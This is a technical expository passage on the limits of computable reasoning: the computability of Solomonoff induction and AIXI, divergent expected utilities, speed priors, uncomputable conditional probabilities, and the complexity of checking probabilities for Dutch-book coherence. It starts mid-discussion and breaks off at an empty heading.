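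An agent can still compute a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value, but it gets no signal that this has happened. If it has to bet, it must stop at one of these estimates. Sterkenburg argues that if a program can apply the agent's stopping rule, the resulting predictions are computable, and Putnam's argument produces a sequence that the agent never learns to predict. If no program can apply the rule, it isn't clear how the agent could.

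### From predictions to choices

Leike and Hutter classify these problems by the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by how much imaginary help a program would need to solve them. The help comes from a halting oracle, a device that always answers correctly whether a given program halts. Their results use these levels:

- Computable: a program can reach any requested precision and report that it has done so.
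- Approximable from below or from above: a program's estimates move towards the answer from one side, with no computable bound on the distance left. M is approximable from below.
- Limit computable: the estimates converge but may move in both directions. A program with a halting oracle could compute the answer. M's predictions are at this level.
- Approximable from above with a halting oracle: even with the oracle, the program gets only one-sided estimates.
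- Limit computable with a halting oracle: the program has the oracle, but its estimates may still move in both directions.
- Limit computable with a stronger oracle: the stronger oracle answers the halting question for programs that themselves consult a halting oracle.

Leike and Hutter require any ideal of reasoning to be at least limit computable, since an ordinary program cannot even approach anything higher.

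Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) addresses the same question for decisions. AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, uses a version of Solomonoff's prior to predict how its environment will respond to its acts, and chooses the acts with the highest expected total reward. Each reward is between 0 and 1, and rewards in the distant future count for less, so the total is finite.

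Some programs complicate the definition of expected reward because they print finitely many digits and then run forever without printing more. A program that stops printing after x contributes to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1), so those two sum to less than M(x). No program can identify all these cases in advance. Suppose one act gives a reward of 1 and the history then ends, while another gives 0.01 and the history continues forever with no further reward. Under the older definition, which counts only endless histories, AIXI chooses the 0.01. Under Leike and Hutter's revised definition, which counts every reward received, it chooses the 1. The revised definition also makes the calculations easier, as these upper limits show.

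| With an unlimited future | Every reward counts | Only endless histories count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value of the best policy | Limit computable | Approximable from above with a halting oracle |
| A policy within a fixed margin of the best | Limit computable | Limit computable with a halting oracle |
| An exactly best policy | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable with a stronger oracle |

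Finding an exactly best policy is harder because two acts may tie. An agent could choose either one, but recognising the tie is difficult because estimates that agree so far may still differ later. An agent that accepts a small loss can avoid this problem.

No program can follow an exactly optimal policy for AIXI, whichever universal machine is used. If one could, there would be a computable environment that gave a reward of 0 while the agent followed the program and 1 on every step after its first deviation. In that environment, the agent would learn to expect almost no reward from following its policy. But it would still assign the environment some fixed positive probability, so deviating would have a higher expected value than following the supposedly optimal policy. For some universal machines, even staying within 1/9 of the best value over a finite lifetime is as hard as the halting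 problem.

These results are largely due to the prior. If the agent knows that its environment follows a particular computable distribution over infinite histories, and the discounting of future rewards is also computable, it can compute a nearly optimal policy. It does this by ignoring everything after the point where the remaining rewards are too small to matter.

### Death or ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's rewards with a general utility function on histories. They require the function to be continuous, meaning that for any given margin, a long enough opening stretch of a history determines the history's utility to within that margin. The button's utility function is not continuous.

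To use a general utility function, one must decide how to interpret the missing probability. One can treat it as the chance that the agent dies, which requires assigning utilities to finite histories as well. Or one can treat it as ignorance about what comes next and allow any way of distributing it among the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter explore a cautious rule that takes the lowest expected utility over all these distributions.

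Whether missing probability is read as death or as ignorance can reverse a preference. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between act 1, which pays 1, and act 2, which pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the payment. The payment on day t counts for 2^−t of its face value. Always choosing act 1 is worth 1. If missing probability means death, always choosing act 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, always choosing act 2 is worth 4/3, because the worst continuation still pays 1 a day, the lowest possible reward.

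The cautious rule also has a computational advantage. If the utility function is continuous, never negative and can be approximated from below, then the best expected utility the agent can achieve can also be approximated from below. Under the death reading, this can fail when rewards may be negative. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and easier computation is a weak reason to adopt it.

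The advantage often disappears once the agent has observed something. In Bolker's theorem, desirability is the ratio V/P, and here the agent can approach both V and P only from below. Wyeth and Hutter note that an agent choosing what to do next can skip the division, since P is the same for every option. But it must still compare two estimates of V that keep rising, and the lower one may later overtake the higher. The agent also needs to know P to decide whether to exchange its prospects for a fixed payment.

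### Sums that do not converge

AIXI's total reward has a limit. Without one, the agent's expected utility may not exist. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that is about to give a new input to an unknown function and cares about the number that comes out. He makes three assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits its observations.
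- A program can calculate, from a hypothesis's code, some positive number that is no greater than the hypothesis's probability. The prior itself need not be computable.
- The size of the utility, ignoring its sign, is always at least as great as some computable function that has no upper limit.

Suppose first that utility equals the output. The hypothesis "the output is 2^(2^n)" needs a fixed amount of code plus roughly 2 log₂ n digits to specify n. Under Solomonoff's prior, its probability is therefore at least about c/n² for some constant c. Utility grows far faster than this probability shrinks, so their product becomes arbitrarily large.

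De Blanc's proof also works if utility grows much more slowly with the output. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs produces from the new input. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, because otherwise some program could calculate a number larger than any program up to and including itself can produce. For each j, de Blanc converts the program that produces B(j) into a hypothesis that fits all the observations and gives the new input an output whose utility has size at least B(j). Because the conversion is mechanical, a program can calculate a number q(j) such that the new hypothesis has probability at least 1/q(j). B(j) is at least q(j) infinitely often, so for infinitely many hypotheses the probability times the utility has size 1 or more, and the sum of these products cannot converge.

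*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to policies and endless sequences of perceptions. If utility has no computable upper bound, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it has no lower bound either, the expected utility is undefined. More evidence doesn't help, because any finite past is consistent with some environments that later yield enormous utilities.

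De Blanc considers a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest solution. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, or care about something other than its perceptions. Even an unbounded utility function can have finite expectations if it is uncomputable. His example is the length of the shortest program that prints the agent's perceptions.

This failure differs from the one in Kosoy's example, where the agent has coherent values that it cannot calculate. The value 20Ω − 10 is a definite number, and an agent with a halting oracle could compute it. When de Blanc's sum diverges, there is no finite number for an oracle to compute, so the averaging rule has no overall value to start from.

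In Bolker's theory, an agent's preferences do not determine its probabilities if its utility function is bounded. De Blanc showed that an agent with Solomonoff's prior and a computable utility function has convergent expectations only if its utilities are bounded. If such an agent's expectations converge, some other prior must therefore fit its preferences equally well.

### Penalising slow programs

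Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a computable alternative in 2002, the speed prior, which makes a hypothesis less probable the longer its program takes to run. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compare it with a variant of their own:

S(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs a program as much as adding one digit to its length. In Schmidhuber's version, the weight is proportional to 2^−2|p| / t(p, x), so each extra digit costs twice as much.

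The penalty limits how much slow programs can still add, and M has no such limit. In the variant, all the strings that no program can print within t steps share a total probability of at most 1/t. Calude and Stay's computable relative of Ω works in the same way. But the penalty also commits the agent to a substantial belief about the world. Before seeing any evidence, the agent is at least 99.9999 per cent sure that it will not meet a string that takes more than a million steps to produce. Nothing about the world seems to support such confidence, and the main reason to adopt it is that the sums then take only a finite amount of work.

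Even so, the number of steps is enormous. Filan and colleagues' method for approximating Schmidhuber's prior on a string of n digits takes about 2^(2n) steps, ignoring smaller factors, which is around 10^60 steps for 100 digits. Their method for the variant takes doubly exponential time. If we take 2^(2^n) as a rough guide, ten digits require about 10^308 steps.

No polynomial-time method can compute either prior. If one could, a fast program could use it to always print the digit that was less likely under the prior. The prior would then fail to learn the resulting sequence, contradicting the proof that it does. This is Putnam's argument again, with "computable in polynomial time" in place of "computable". A predictor that learns every sequence of a given computational difficulty must be harder to compute than those sequences.

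If a polynomial-time program generates the sequence, both priors make a number of errors that grows only logarithmically. Approximating Schmidhuber's prior along such a sequence takes only polynomial time, while approximating the variant takes exponential time. For random data, Filan and colleagues prove a guarantee only for their slower variant. If a fast program can estimate the true distribution to within a constant factor, then over n digits the variant loses at most on the order of √(n log n) more than a forecaster who knows that distribution.

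A predictor can approximate Solomonoff's prior closely on average and still predict badly in some environments. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) covers predictors whose average divergence from the universal mixture is at most η. In an environment whose shortest description has K digits, such a predictor's total error can be on the order of η × 2^K, or about a billion times η when K = 30. The error can be this large because the mixture gives that environment a weight of only about 2^−K, so errors there barely affect the average.

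*Learning with Simulators* (2026) draws approximate samples from a time-limited universal distribution instead of calculating probabilities. According to the paper, the probabilities could be computed efficiently, roughly speaking, only if there were no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the assumption that such functions exist. Sampling is possible even if they do, because a learner can run a randomly chosen program for a limited time without knowing how many other programs would have printed the same thing.

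## Conditioning on an exact measurement

No program can compute the predictions of Solomonoff's prior, which is itself uncomputable. If an agent instead has a computable prior and a bounded, computable utility function, its overall expected utility is computable. But the agent also needs a desirability for each thing it might learn. Desirability is a conditional expectation, so the agent must be able to condition its prior as well as compute it.

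Suppose the agent reads a gauge whose needle can stop anywhere between 0 and 1. If all positions are equally likely, each exact position, such as 1/3, has probability zero, and the ratio V/P that defines desirability becomes 0/0. The needle still stops at one of these positions, so an event with probability zero can happen.

Mathematicians deal with this by defining the conditional probability of an event A for all readings at once, as a function of the reading whose average over any range equals the ordinary conditional probability of A given that range. This extends the averaging rule from a few alternatives to a continuum. Many functions qualify, because changing the values at a few exact readings leaves every average the same. If one of them is continuous, any other continuous function that qualifies agrees with it at every reading the needle can come close to, and statisticians use its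 values.

In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (2010), Ackerman, Freer and Roy constructed a computable prior for which the probabilities conditional on an exact measurement exist but no program can compute them.

### Halting times hidden in the digits

All computer programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A random draw picks program n with probability 0.8 × 5^−n. Coin tosses then supply the binary digits of the gauge reading. If the chosen program never halts, every toss is fair. If it halts at step t, every toss is fair except toss t + 1, which gives 0 with probability 2/3.

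A computer can easily simulate this. Before producing each digit, it runs the chosen program for one more step and checks whether the program has just halted.

The probabilities of intervals are computable too. If a program halts at step t, the density of the reading (its probability per unit of length) alternates between 4/3 and 2/3 on stripes of width 2^−(t+1). If t = 2, there are eight stripes of width 1/8. The interval from 0 to 1/4 covers one stripe of each kind, so its probability is (4/3 + 2/3)/8 = 1/4, the same as if the program never halted. For an interval whose endpoints have m binary digits, running the program for m steps is enough, because if it halts later, the interval contains equal numbers of both kinds of stripe and its probability equals its length.

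At an exact reading they don't cancel, because the reading lies in one particular stripe at every scale. Suppose program 0 is an obvious endless loop, and the agent's utility is 1 if the draw picked program 0 and 0 otherwise. The desirability of the exact reading x is then the probability of program 0 given x. By Bayes' rule this is 0.8 divided by the total density at x, which simplifies to 3/τ, where

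τ = a₀ + a₁/5 + a₂/25 + a₃/125 + ...

Here aₙ is 3 if program n never halts. If it halts, aₙ is 2 or 4, depending on which stripe x lies in. The aₙ are therefore the base-5 digits of τ, and they record which programs halt. Since a₀ = 3, the possibilities for program 1 are as follows.

| a₁ | Program 1 | τ | Desirability of the reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Halts | 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.833 to 0.857 |
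| 3 | Never halts | 3.7 to 3.8 | 0.789 to 0.811 |
| 4 | Halts | 3.9 to 4.0 | 0.750 to 0.769 |

An agent that knew the desirability of a reading such as 1/3 to within 0.01 could tell whether program 1 ever halts. With more precision, it could do the same for programs 2, 3 and so on. A program that computed this desirability to arbitrary precision would therefore solve the halting problem. Conversely, an agent with a halting oracle could compute the desirability.

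Ackerman and colleagues prove that every program for computing these conditional probabilities fails on a set of readings with a total probability of at least 1/6, and that no program can make the average error arbitrarily small.

A conditional probability that cannot be computed exactly can sometimes still be approximated well on average. In a simpler example from the same paper, a fair coin decides how to set the needle. On heads, its position is a fraction picked at random from a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, and on tails it can be anywhere. An exact reading shows how the coin landed, since a fraction means heads and an irrational number means tails. No finite number of digits can distinguish the two, so a program that reads digits cannot compute the answer. It can still be right nearly all the time if it guesses heads only when the reading is extremely close to one of the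 first few fractions on the list, which have most of the probability if the coin lands heads. The result about averages rules out any similar shortcut when the prior encodes halting times.

### Smoothness and approximation

In the halting construction, the density jumps at the edges of the stripes. Ackerman and colleagues removed the jumps by replacing the biased digit with a smooth random quantity. The conditional probabilities are then infinitely differentiable functions of the reading, but they still encode the halting problem, so the jumps do not cause the difficulty.

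Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2015), in *On Computability and Disintegration*, give a simpler smooth example, which uses cosine waves. Each program m has two labels, 2m and 2m + 1, and the random draw picks a label. If program m halts at step t, the density for label 2m at the reading x is

2^−(m+2) × [1 + cos(2^(t+1) π x)]

If the program never halts, the density is 2^−(m+2) everywhere. The density for label 2m + 1 is chosen so that the two always sum to 2^−(m+1). The densities for all labels sum to 1 at every reading, so each one is the conditional probability of its label. At the reading 0 the cosine is 1, so label 6, which belongs to program 3, has conditional probability 1/16 if program 3 halts and 1/32 if it doesn't.

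To use smoothness, the agent would have to know how close two readings must be for their conditional probabilities to be close. A program that halts at step t produces waves of length 2^−t, and no computable bound on t covers every program that halts.

An agent that knows its prior only approximately is even worse off. If a prior gives the exact reading x probability zero, moving one millionth of the total probability onto x, paired with whatever hidden facts one likes, hardly changes the prior, but the probabilities conditional on x then depend entirely on that millionth. Ackerman and colleagues conclude that knowing the joint distribution to any finite accuracy does not constrain the probabilities given one exact reading at all. They also prove that no general-purpose conditioning program can be even minimally informative in every case. Given a program that reads descriptions of priors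 and outputs only true statements about the conditional probabilities, one can rewrite the description of any computable prior so that the program outputs nothing informative about a chosen reading.

### An uncomputable edge

Bauwens, Shen and Takahashi (2016), in *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited*, describe a simple example that starts with a uniform distribution on a square with sides of length 1. Let the horizontal coordinate be the gauge reading and the height be the agent's utility. The example also uses a computable, increasing sequence of fractions a₁, a₂, a₃, ... whose limit α is uncomputable, such as the running totals that approach Chaitin's constant from below.

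We now move some of the probability sideways. At heights below a₁, we move everything in the left half of the square into the right half. Between a₁ and a₂, we move everything in the leftmost quarter into the quarter next to it. Between a₂ and a₃, we move everything in the leftmost eighth into the eighth next to it, and so on. Above α, nothing moves.

The new distribution is computable. If a rectangle's left and right edges are multiples of 2^−n, only the first n moves can move probability across those edges, so the rectangle's probability depends on at most the first n fractions.

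If the reading is below 2^−k, the height is uniform between a_k and 1, and its expected value is (1 + a_k)/2. If the sequence a_k starts 0.2, 0.5, 0.56, then a reading below 1/2 has desirability 0.6, a reading below 1/4 has desirability 0.75, and a reading below 1/8 has desirability 0.78. As the interval narrows to the exact reading 0, the conditional distribution approaches the uniform distribution on [α, 1], and the desirability approaches (1 + α)/2, which is uncomputable because α is.

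An agent could reasonably ignore a difficulty that affects only one of infinitely many readings. Bauwens and colleagues therefore modify the example by moving all the probability below height α onto vertical lines at binary fractions. With probability 1 − α, the reading is not a binary fraction, and the conditional distribution is then uniform on [α, 1].

The digits of the reading don't help compute α either. If a program could use them to compute α for a set of readings with positive probability, it would work for most readings in some short interval. A majority vote over the program's outputs on that interval would then give α without any reading.

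A drawback of the modified example is that its conditional distribution is not a continuous function of the reading, whereas those in the halting constructions are.

### When conditioning works

Statisticians routinely condition on continuous measurements, and Ackerman and colleagues also prove theorems that explain why they usually succeed. If the observation is discrete, so that each possible value has positive probability, conditioning is computable. The agent can draw samples from its prior and keep only those that match the observation. This is slow when the observation is improbable, and computability doesn't guarantee efficient conditioning, even in finite models.

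An agent can compute its expectation given a continuous reading if it can compute the density of the reading given each possible hidden state, and if this density is positive and bounded. Bayes' rule then gives the expectation as a ratio of two computable averages. In the halting construction, the density is positive and never exceeds 4/3, but no program can compute it, because it is flat exactly when the hidden program never halts.

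Measurement noise can supply the missing density. Suppose the gauge shows the true value plus a random error that is independent of everything else and has a bounded, computable density. The density of a reading x given a true value u is then the error density at x − u, which the agent can compute however complicated its prior over true values is. Ackerman and colleagues prove that conditioning on the noisy reading is always computable under these assumptions, even when conditioning on the true value is not.

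Noise works in the halting construction because it blurs the stripes. If the error is typically about 2^−20 (one millionth), the stripes of a program that halts at step 30 are some 2,000 times narrower than the error. The noisy reading carries almost no information about them, so the agent can safely ignore programs that run for longer than 30 steps.

An agent can't use this to find the answer for an exact reading by pretending that the gauge is slightly noisy. The computed probabilities approach the correct ones as the imagined noise shrinks, but no program can take a desired accuracy and output a noise level small enough to achieve it. Such a program could be used to compute the noiseless answer.

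Real instruments have errors, so the theorem about noise probably covers most of the measurements an agent will make. But the theorem requires the error to be independent, so it doesn't apply if, for example, the size of the error depends on the hidden facts the agent wants to learn about. Symmetry can sometimes help where no density exists. If the order of a series of observations doesn't affect their probability, the agent can turn a method for sampling the series into a method for learning about the process behind it.

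### Can the agent refuse to consider exact readings?

In Jeffrey's theory as Bolker axiomatised it, every event except the impossible one has positive probability, so "the needle is at exactly 1/3" is not an event that the agent has to value. The agent may learn that the needle is between 0.333 and 0.334, and later that it is in a narrower interval, but never learns its exact position.

This reply achieves a good deal. Ackerman and colleagues show that, given a computable prior, one can compute probabilities conditional on any interval with positive probability, provided its endpoints have probability zero. Every interval with binary fractions as endpoints meets this condition in all the examples above except the two that put probability on particular fractions. The agent can therefore compute the desirability of each such interval, and these desirabilities obey the averaging rule.

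*A domain-theoretic framework for conditional probability and Bayesian updating in programming* (2025) takes a similar approach to events in general, admitting only properties that a finite observation can confirm. Such an observation can confirm that a needle is strictly between 0.3 and 0.4, but not that it is at exactly 1/3. Restricting events in this way, along with some rewriting of the usual ratio, makes conditional probability computable.

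However, an event can have a positive probability that no program can compute. Under Kosoy's prior, "the button is pressed at some time" is such an event. Infinitely many intervals can also combine into one. Suppose the reading is uniform, and divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of length 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, one for each program. The probability that the needle is in an interval whose program halts is uncomputable, because its binary digits show which programs halt. Bolker's theorem covers infinite disjunctions, so it includes this event. To benefit fully from the reply, an agent must therefore restrict itself to finite combinations of intervals, much as Demski's answer about the button required the agent to give up infinite sums.

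Even an agent that does this may want to know how much its valuations could still change. For nearly every reading, the desirabilities of narrowing intervals approach a limit. The exceptions have total probability zero. Bauwens and colleagues give one in which a conditional probability swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Even when there is a limit, the agent can compute every term of the sequence without knowing how close that term is to the limit. For priors with a unique continuous conditional distribution, Ackerman and colleagues prove that conditioning on exact readings is precisely as hard as finding the limit of a convergent sequence without knowing how fast it converges.

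In the halting construction, an agent deciding how precise a gauge to buy can compute how much any given number of extra digits would change its valuation on average. But no program can take a margin of error and output a number of digits after which all further digits together would change the valuation, on average, by less than that margin.

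## Checking a finite list of probabilities

An agent that derives every probability from one definite prior is automatically coherent, but deriving them can take too long or be impossible. A bounded agent, one with limited computing time and memory, might instead state each event's probability directly and then check that the probabilities are coherent. A program can always do this check for finitely many events, so what matters is how long it takes.

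Suppose an agent gives A probability 0.6, B probability 0.6, and "A and B" probability 0.1. None of these numbers looks wrong by itself, but together they imply that "A or B" has probability 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, so no distribution fits all three.

### Turning the mistake into a loss

A bookmaker who knows these numbers can make money from the agent. A ticket on an event pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. An agent that gives the event probability 0.6 regards 0.6 as a fair price for the ticket, and we assume that it will buy or sell at that price. The bookmaker sells the agent tickets on A and B for 0.6 each, and buys a ticket on "A and B" from the agent for 0.1. The agent has then paid a net 1.1 before any ticket pays out.

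| What happens | Agent collects on A and B | Agent pays on "A and B" | Agent's overall result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 2 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |

The agent loses at least 0.1 whatever happens, so these three bets are a Dutch book. If it had given "A and B" probability 0.2, the same bets would have cost it 1 and returned 1 if at least one of the events happened, so it could have broken even. Any value from 0.2 to 0.6 is coherent.

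Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that an agent with incoherent prices can always be made to lose money whatever happens. *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) gives a proof that needs little more than school mathematics. Let pⱼ be the agent's price for a ticket on the j-th event, and let the bookmaker choose sⱼ, the number of tickets the agent must buy (or sell, if sⱼ is negative). If vⱼ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the agent's result is the sum of sⱼ(vⱼ − pⱼ). According to the theorem, either some choice of stakes sⱼ makes this sum negative in every possible case, or some probability distribution agrees with all the prices, but not both.

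Both cannot hold, because if a distribution agrees with the prices, the agent's average result under that distribution is zero for any stakes, so the agent cannot lose in every case. Mundici uses a theorem of linear algebra to show that at least one must hold. If no stakes make the agent lose in every case, some weighting of the cases makes each ticket break even on average, and those weights are the distribution.

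The argument depends on the agent's willingness to take either side of a bet at the same price. Mundici remarks that real bookmakers and their customers never swap roles like this.

### Boole's problem

George Boole posed the general problem in 1854 as using the probabilities of some events "to find the probability of some other event connected with them". De Finetti later proved that, if the given probabilities are coherent, the possible answers form an interval that includes its endpoints, like the one from 0.2 to 0.6 above. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson brought the problem to artificial intelligence in 1986. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, notes that several people had independently rediscovered it before then.

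The yes-or-no version, probabilistic satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether any distribution fits a list of logical formulas with a probability for each. Finger's example is a doctor who thinks that a disease requires at least two of three genes. Among patients with the disease, each gene is present 60 per cent of the time. If the doctor were right, these patients would have an average of at least 2 of the genes, but the average in the data is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A bookmaker could exploit someone who believed both the doctor's theory and the data by buying from them a ticket on each gene and selling them a ticket on each of the three statements "at least one of these two genes is present". They would lose at least 0.2 under all eight possible combinations of present and absent genes.

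An undated forum post, *Dutch book question*, asks whether a polynomial-time algorithm can tell if a finite table of probabilities is open to a Dutch book, and whether the problem's resemblance to Boolean satisfiability is superficial. If the table lists each of the most specific cases separately, it is enough to check that no entry is negative and that the entries sum to 1. If the table lists formulas, the resemblance to satisfiability is more than superficial.

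### Many unknowns, few of them needed

We can write the problem as a system of linear equations, with one unknown for each way of setting the variables to true or false. In the first example, let a, b, c and d be the probabilities of "both", "only A", "only B" and "neither". The equations are

a + b + c + d = 1
a + b = 0.6
a + c = 0.6
a = 0.1

They give b = c = 0.5 and d = −0.1. A probability cannot be negative, so no distribution fits.

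With n variables and m formulas, there are m + 1 equations and 2^n unknowns, which is about 1.4 × 10^42 unknowns for 140 variables. That is too many values to list, but Georgakopoulos and colleagues pointed out that a solution can still be written down, because whenever one exists, there is one with at most m + 1 non-zero entries.

To see why, suppose that A and B each have probability 1/2, and start from the distribution that gives each of the four cases 1/4. Subtract the same amount from "only A" and "only B", and add that amount to each of "both" and "neither". The probabilities of A and B do not change, nor does the total. When the amount reaches 1/4, "only A" and "only B" have probability 0, and the two remaining cases, with probability 1/2 each, give A and B the same probabilities as the original four did.

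The same argument works in general. Each case contributes a column of m + 1 numbers to the equations: a 1 for the total, then a 1 or a 0 for each of the m formulas, depending on whether it is true in that case. Any m + 2 such columns are linearly dependent. So if more than m + 1 cases have positive probability, we can move probability among them in a way that keeps every equation true. We continue until one case reaches zero, and repeat until at most m + 1 cases have positive probability.

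For 300 formulas in 140 variables, 301 cases are therefore enough. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also showed that the probabilities of these cases are fractions short enough to write down. Anyone given the cases and the fractions can quickly evaluate the formulas, add up the probabilities and confirm that the list is coherent, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard, because satisfiability is a special case. When every formula has probability 1, a distribution exists exactly when some setting of the variables makes all the formulas true.

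Boole's original question is hard to answer even roughly. If the agent has stated no probabilities, the highest coherent probability for a formula is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't, so a fast method that always found this upper limit to within 0.49 would decide satisfiability. A fast coherence check would let the agent answer Boole's question by bisection. Starting from one coherent value, the agent would need about seven checks to locate either end of the interval of coherent probabilities to within 0.01.

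### Hard even when the logic is easy

Satisfiability is easy when each clause has at most two variables, but checking whether probabilities assigned to such clauses are coherent is still NP-complete. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved this by a reduction from the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour.

For each region, the list gives probability 1/3 to each of the statements "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue". It gives probability 1 to the statements that no region has two colours and that no two neighbours share one. Each of these involves only two variables ("this region isn't red or that one isn't"). Without the 1/3 probabilities, leaving every region uncoloured would satisfy them all. But a region's three colours exclude each other and their probabilities sum to 1, so every case with positive probability must give each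 region exactly one colour. A distribution that fits the list therefore exists only if the map has a proper colouring. If it has one, cycling the colours produces two more, and giving each of the three colourings probability 1/3 fits the list.

A map with a central region surrounded by a ring of 101 others has no proper colouring with three colours. The ring would have to alternate between the two colours not used for the centre, which is impossible with an odd number of regions. But if we leave out any one region, the rest have a proper colouring. An agent could therefore check its probabilities for any 101 of the 102 regions and find nothing wrong.

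Structure can make the check easier, though. Georgakopoulos and colleagues gave a polynomial-time method for two-variable clauses whose links between variables never form a loop. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) also handles links that form loops. It uses treewidth, a number that measures how far the links depart from a tree. For true-or-false events and linear conditions, its method runs in time polynomial in the length of the list for any fixed treewidth, although the running time may rise steeply as the treewidth grows. This method would handle the map with the ring, because the map's treewidth is small however many regions the ring contains.

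### Conditional probabilities

If the agent states that x has probability 0.3 given y, we can multiply through by P(y) and write P(x and y) − 0.3 × P(y) = 0. This is another linear equation, and the problem remains NP-complete.

The difficulty of checking a list changes if the agent compares conditional probabilities without stating their values, because multiplying out "x is more likely given y than z is given w" produces products of unknowns. Bläser, Dörfler and van der Zander (2025) review earlier results on such lists in *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability*. Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and Nimrod Megiddo showed that a program needs only a polynomial amount of memory to check them. Milan Mossé and colleagues later proved that the problem is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is at least as hard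 as any problem in NP and may well be harder.

A few non-zero entries are still enough for these lists, but they may be impossible to write as fractions. Suppose an agent gives "A and B" probability 1/2 and says that A given B is exactly as likely as B. Then P(B) × P(B) = 1/2, so P(B) is the square root of 1/2, which is irrational. Ganian and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions, their result for small treewidth does not extend to polynomial conditions.

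### What solvers find

Practical solvers use column generation to avoid writing down all 2^n unknowns. They start with a small set of cases and add others as needed. In terms of bets, the solver at each stage has stakes that make the agent lose in every case considered so far, and it searches for a case in which the agent doesn't lose. If it finds one, it adds that case and recalculates. If none exists, the stakes are a Dutch book. If the list is coherent, the solver eventually has enough cases to build a distribution that matches the listed probabilities.

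The search for the next case is itself NP-hard in general. Georgakopoulos and colleagues identified it as maximum satisfiability, the problem of setting the variables so that the true clauses have the greatest total weight. They showed that a fast method for solving this problem would also give a fast way to check probabilities. *Probabilistic Logic under Coherence* (Biazzo, Gilio and colleagues, 2001) reduces reasoning under de Finetti's coherence principle to standard tasks of this kind, so column generation applies there as well.

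By the early 1990s, programs had solved lists of 300 statements in 140 variables. In a 2011 paper, also called *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, Finger and De Bona tried newer methods on random lists. Most statements in these lists were three-variable clauses with probability 1, and the rest gave single variables a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Researchers looked for a phase transition like the well-known one in ordinary satisfiability. There, nearly all random formulas are satisfiable when there are few clauses per variable and unsatisfiable when there are many, and solvers are quick in both regions. The hard formulas cluster around the transition, at about 4.3 clauses per variable.

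| Method | Size of the test lists | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into ordinary satisfiability | 40 variables, 4 uncertain probabilities | Transition at about 4 clauses per variable |
| Older linear programming | The same lists | Much slower, no transition |
| Column generation with a satisfiability solver | 150 variables, 12 uncertain probabilities | Transition at about 3.9 |

Near the transition, the translation became almost impractical even with only six uncertain probabilities. Away from the transition, the third method took 0.76 seconds to confirm that a list with 400 variables, 400 clauses and 50 uncertain probabilities was coherent. It took 29.4 seconds to reject one with 200 variables, 800 clauses and 100 uncertain probabilities. Finger notes that nobody has a polynomial bound on the number of steps column generation takes. A real agent's beliefs are not random, so they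 may be easier to check because they have a simple structure, or harder because the agent has already corrected the obvious mistakes.

### Adding desirabilities

The same equations can check desirabilities too, with a second unknown for each case. Suppose utilities lie between −10 and 10. If πᵢ is the probability of case i, let νᵢ be its probability times its utility, with

−10πᵢ ≤ νᵢ ≤ 10πᵢ

V(E), the second measure in Bolker's theorem, is the sum of νᵢ over the cases in which an event E is true. The statement "E has desirability d" becomes V(E) − d × P(E) = 0, which is linear because d is a number the agent has supplied. The bounds are also linear, and they ensure that a case with probability zero adds nothing to V. We must also require P(E) to be positive, since otherwise E has no desirability.

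For example, suppose that A and B are incompatible and an agent gives A desirability 10, B desirability −2 and "A or B" desirability 4. Then 10P(A) − 2P(B) = 4P(A) + 4P(B), so P(A) = P(B). These desirabilities are coherent on their own, and so are the probabilities P(A) = 0.2 and P(B) = 0.6, but an agent can't coherently hold both.

One can even do without the second set of unknowns. Invent an event G, "the good outcome", and let the utility of each case set the chance of G in that case, from 0 at utility −10 to 1 at utility 10. An event with desirability d then has

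P(G given E) = (d + 10)/20

Desirabilities of 10 for A and −2 for B become conditional probabilities of 1 and 0.4. If A has probability 0.2 and B has 0.6, the probability of G given "A or B" is (0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4)/0.8 = 0.55, which corresponds to a desirability of 1, as the averaging rule requires.

Desirabilities are therefore no harder to check than conditional probabilities. The problem is still NP-complete, and the same solvers work. If the agent states m probabilities and r desirabilities, and gives positive probability to every event whose desirability it states, then m + r + 1 cases are enough, counting G and not-G separately. The betting argument applies less directly, because G is only a device for the calculation and nobody could settle a bet on it.

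Preferences stated without numbers are harder to handle. "A is better than B" means that V(A)/P(A) is greater than V(B)/P(B), and multiplying out gives products of unknowns unless the agent has also stated P(A) and P(B). A list of such preferences, like the ranking in Bolker's theorem, therefore leads to polynomial conditions like those for comparing conditional probabilities, although checking the list may be an easier special case.

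### When the bookmaker is bounded too

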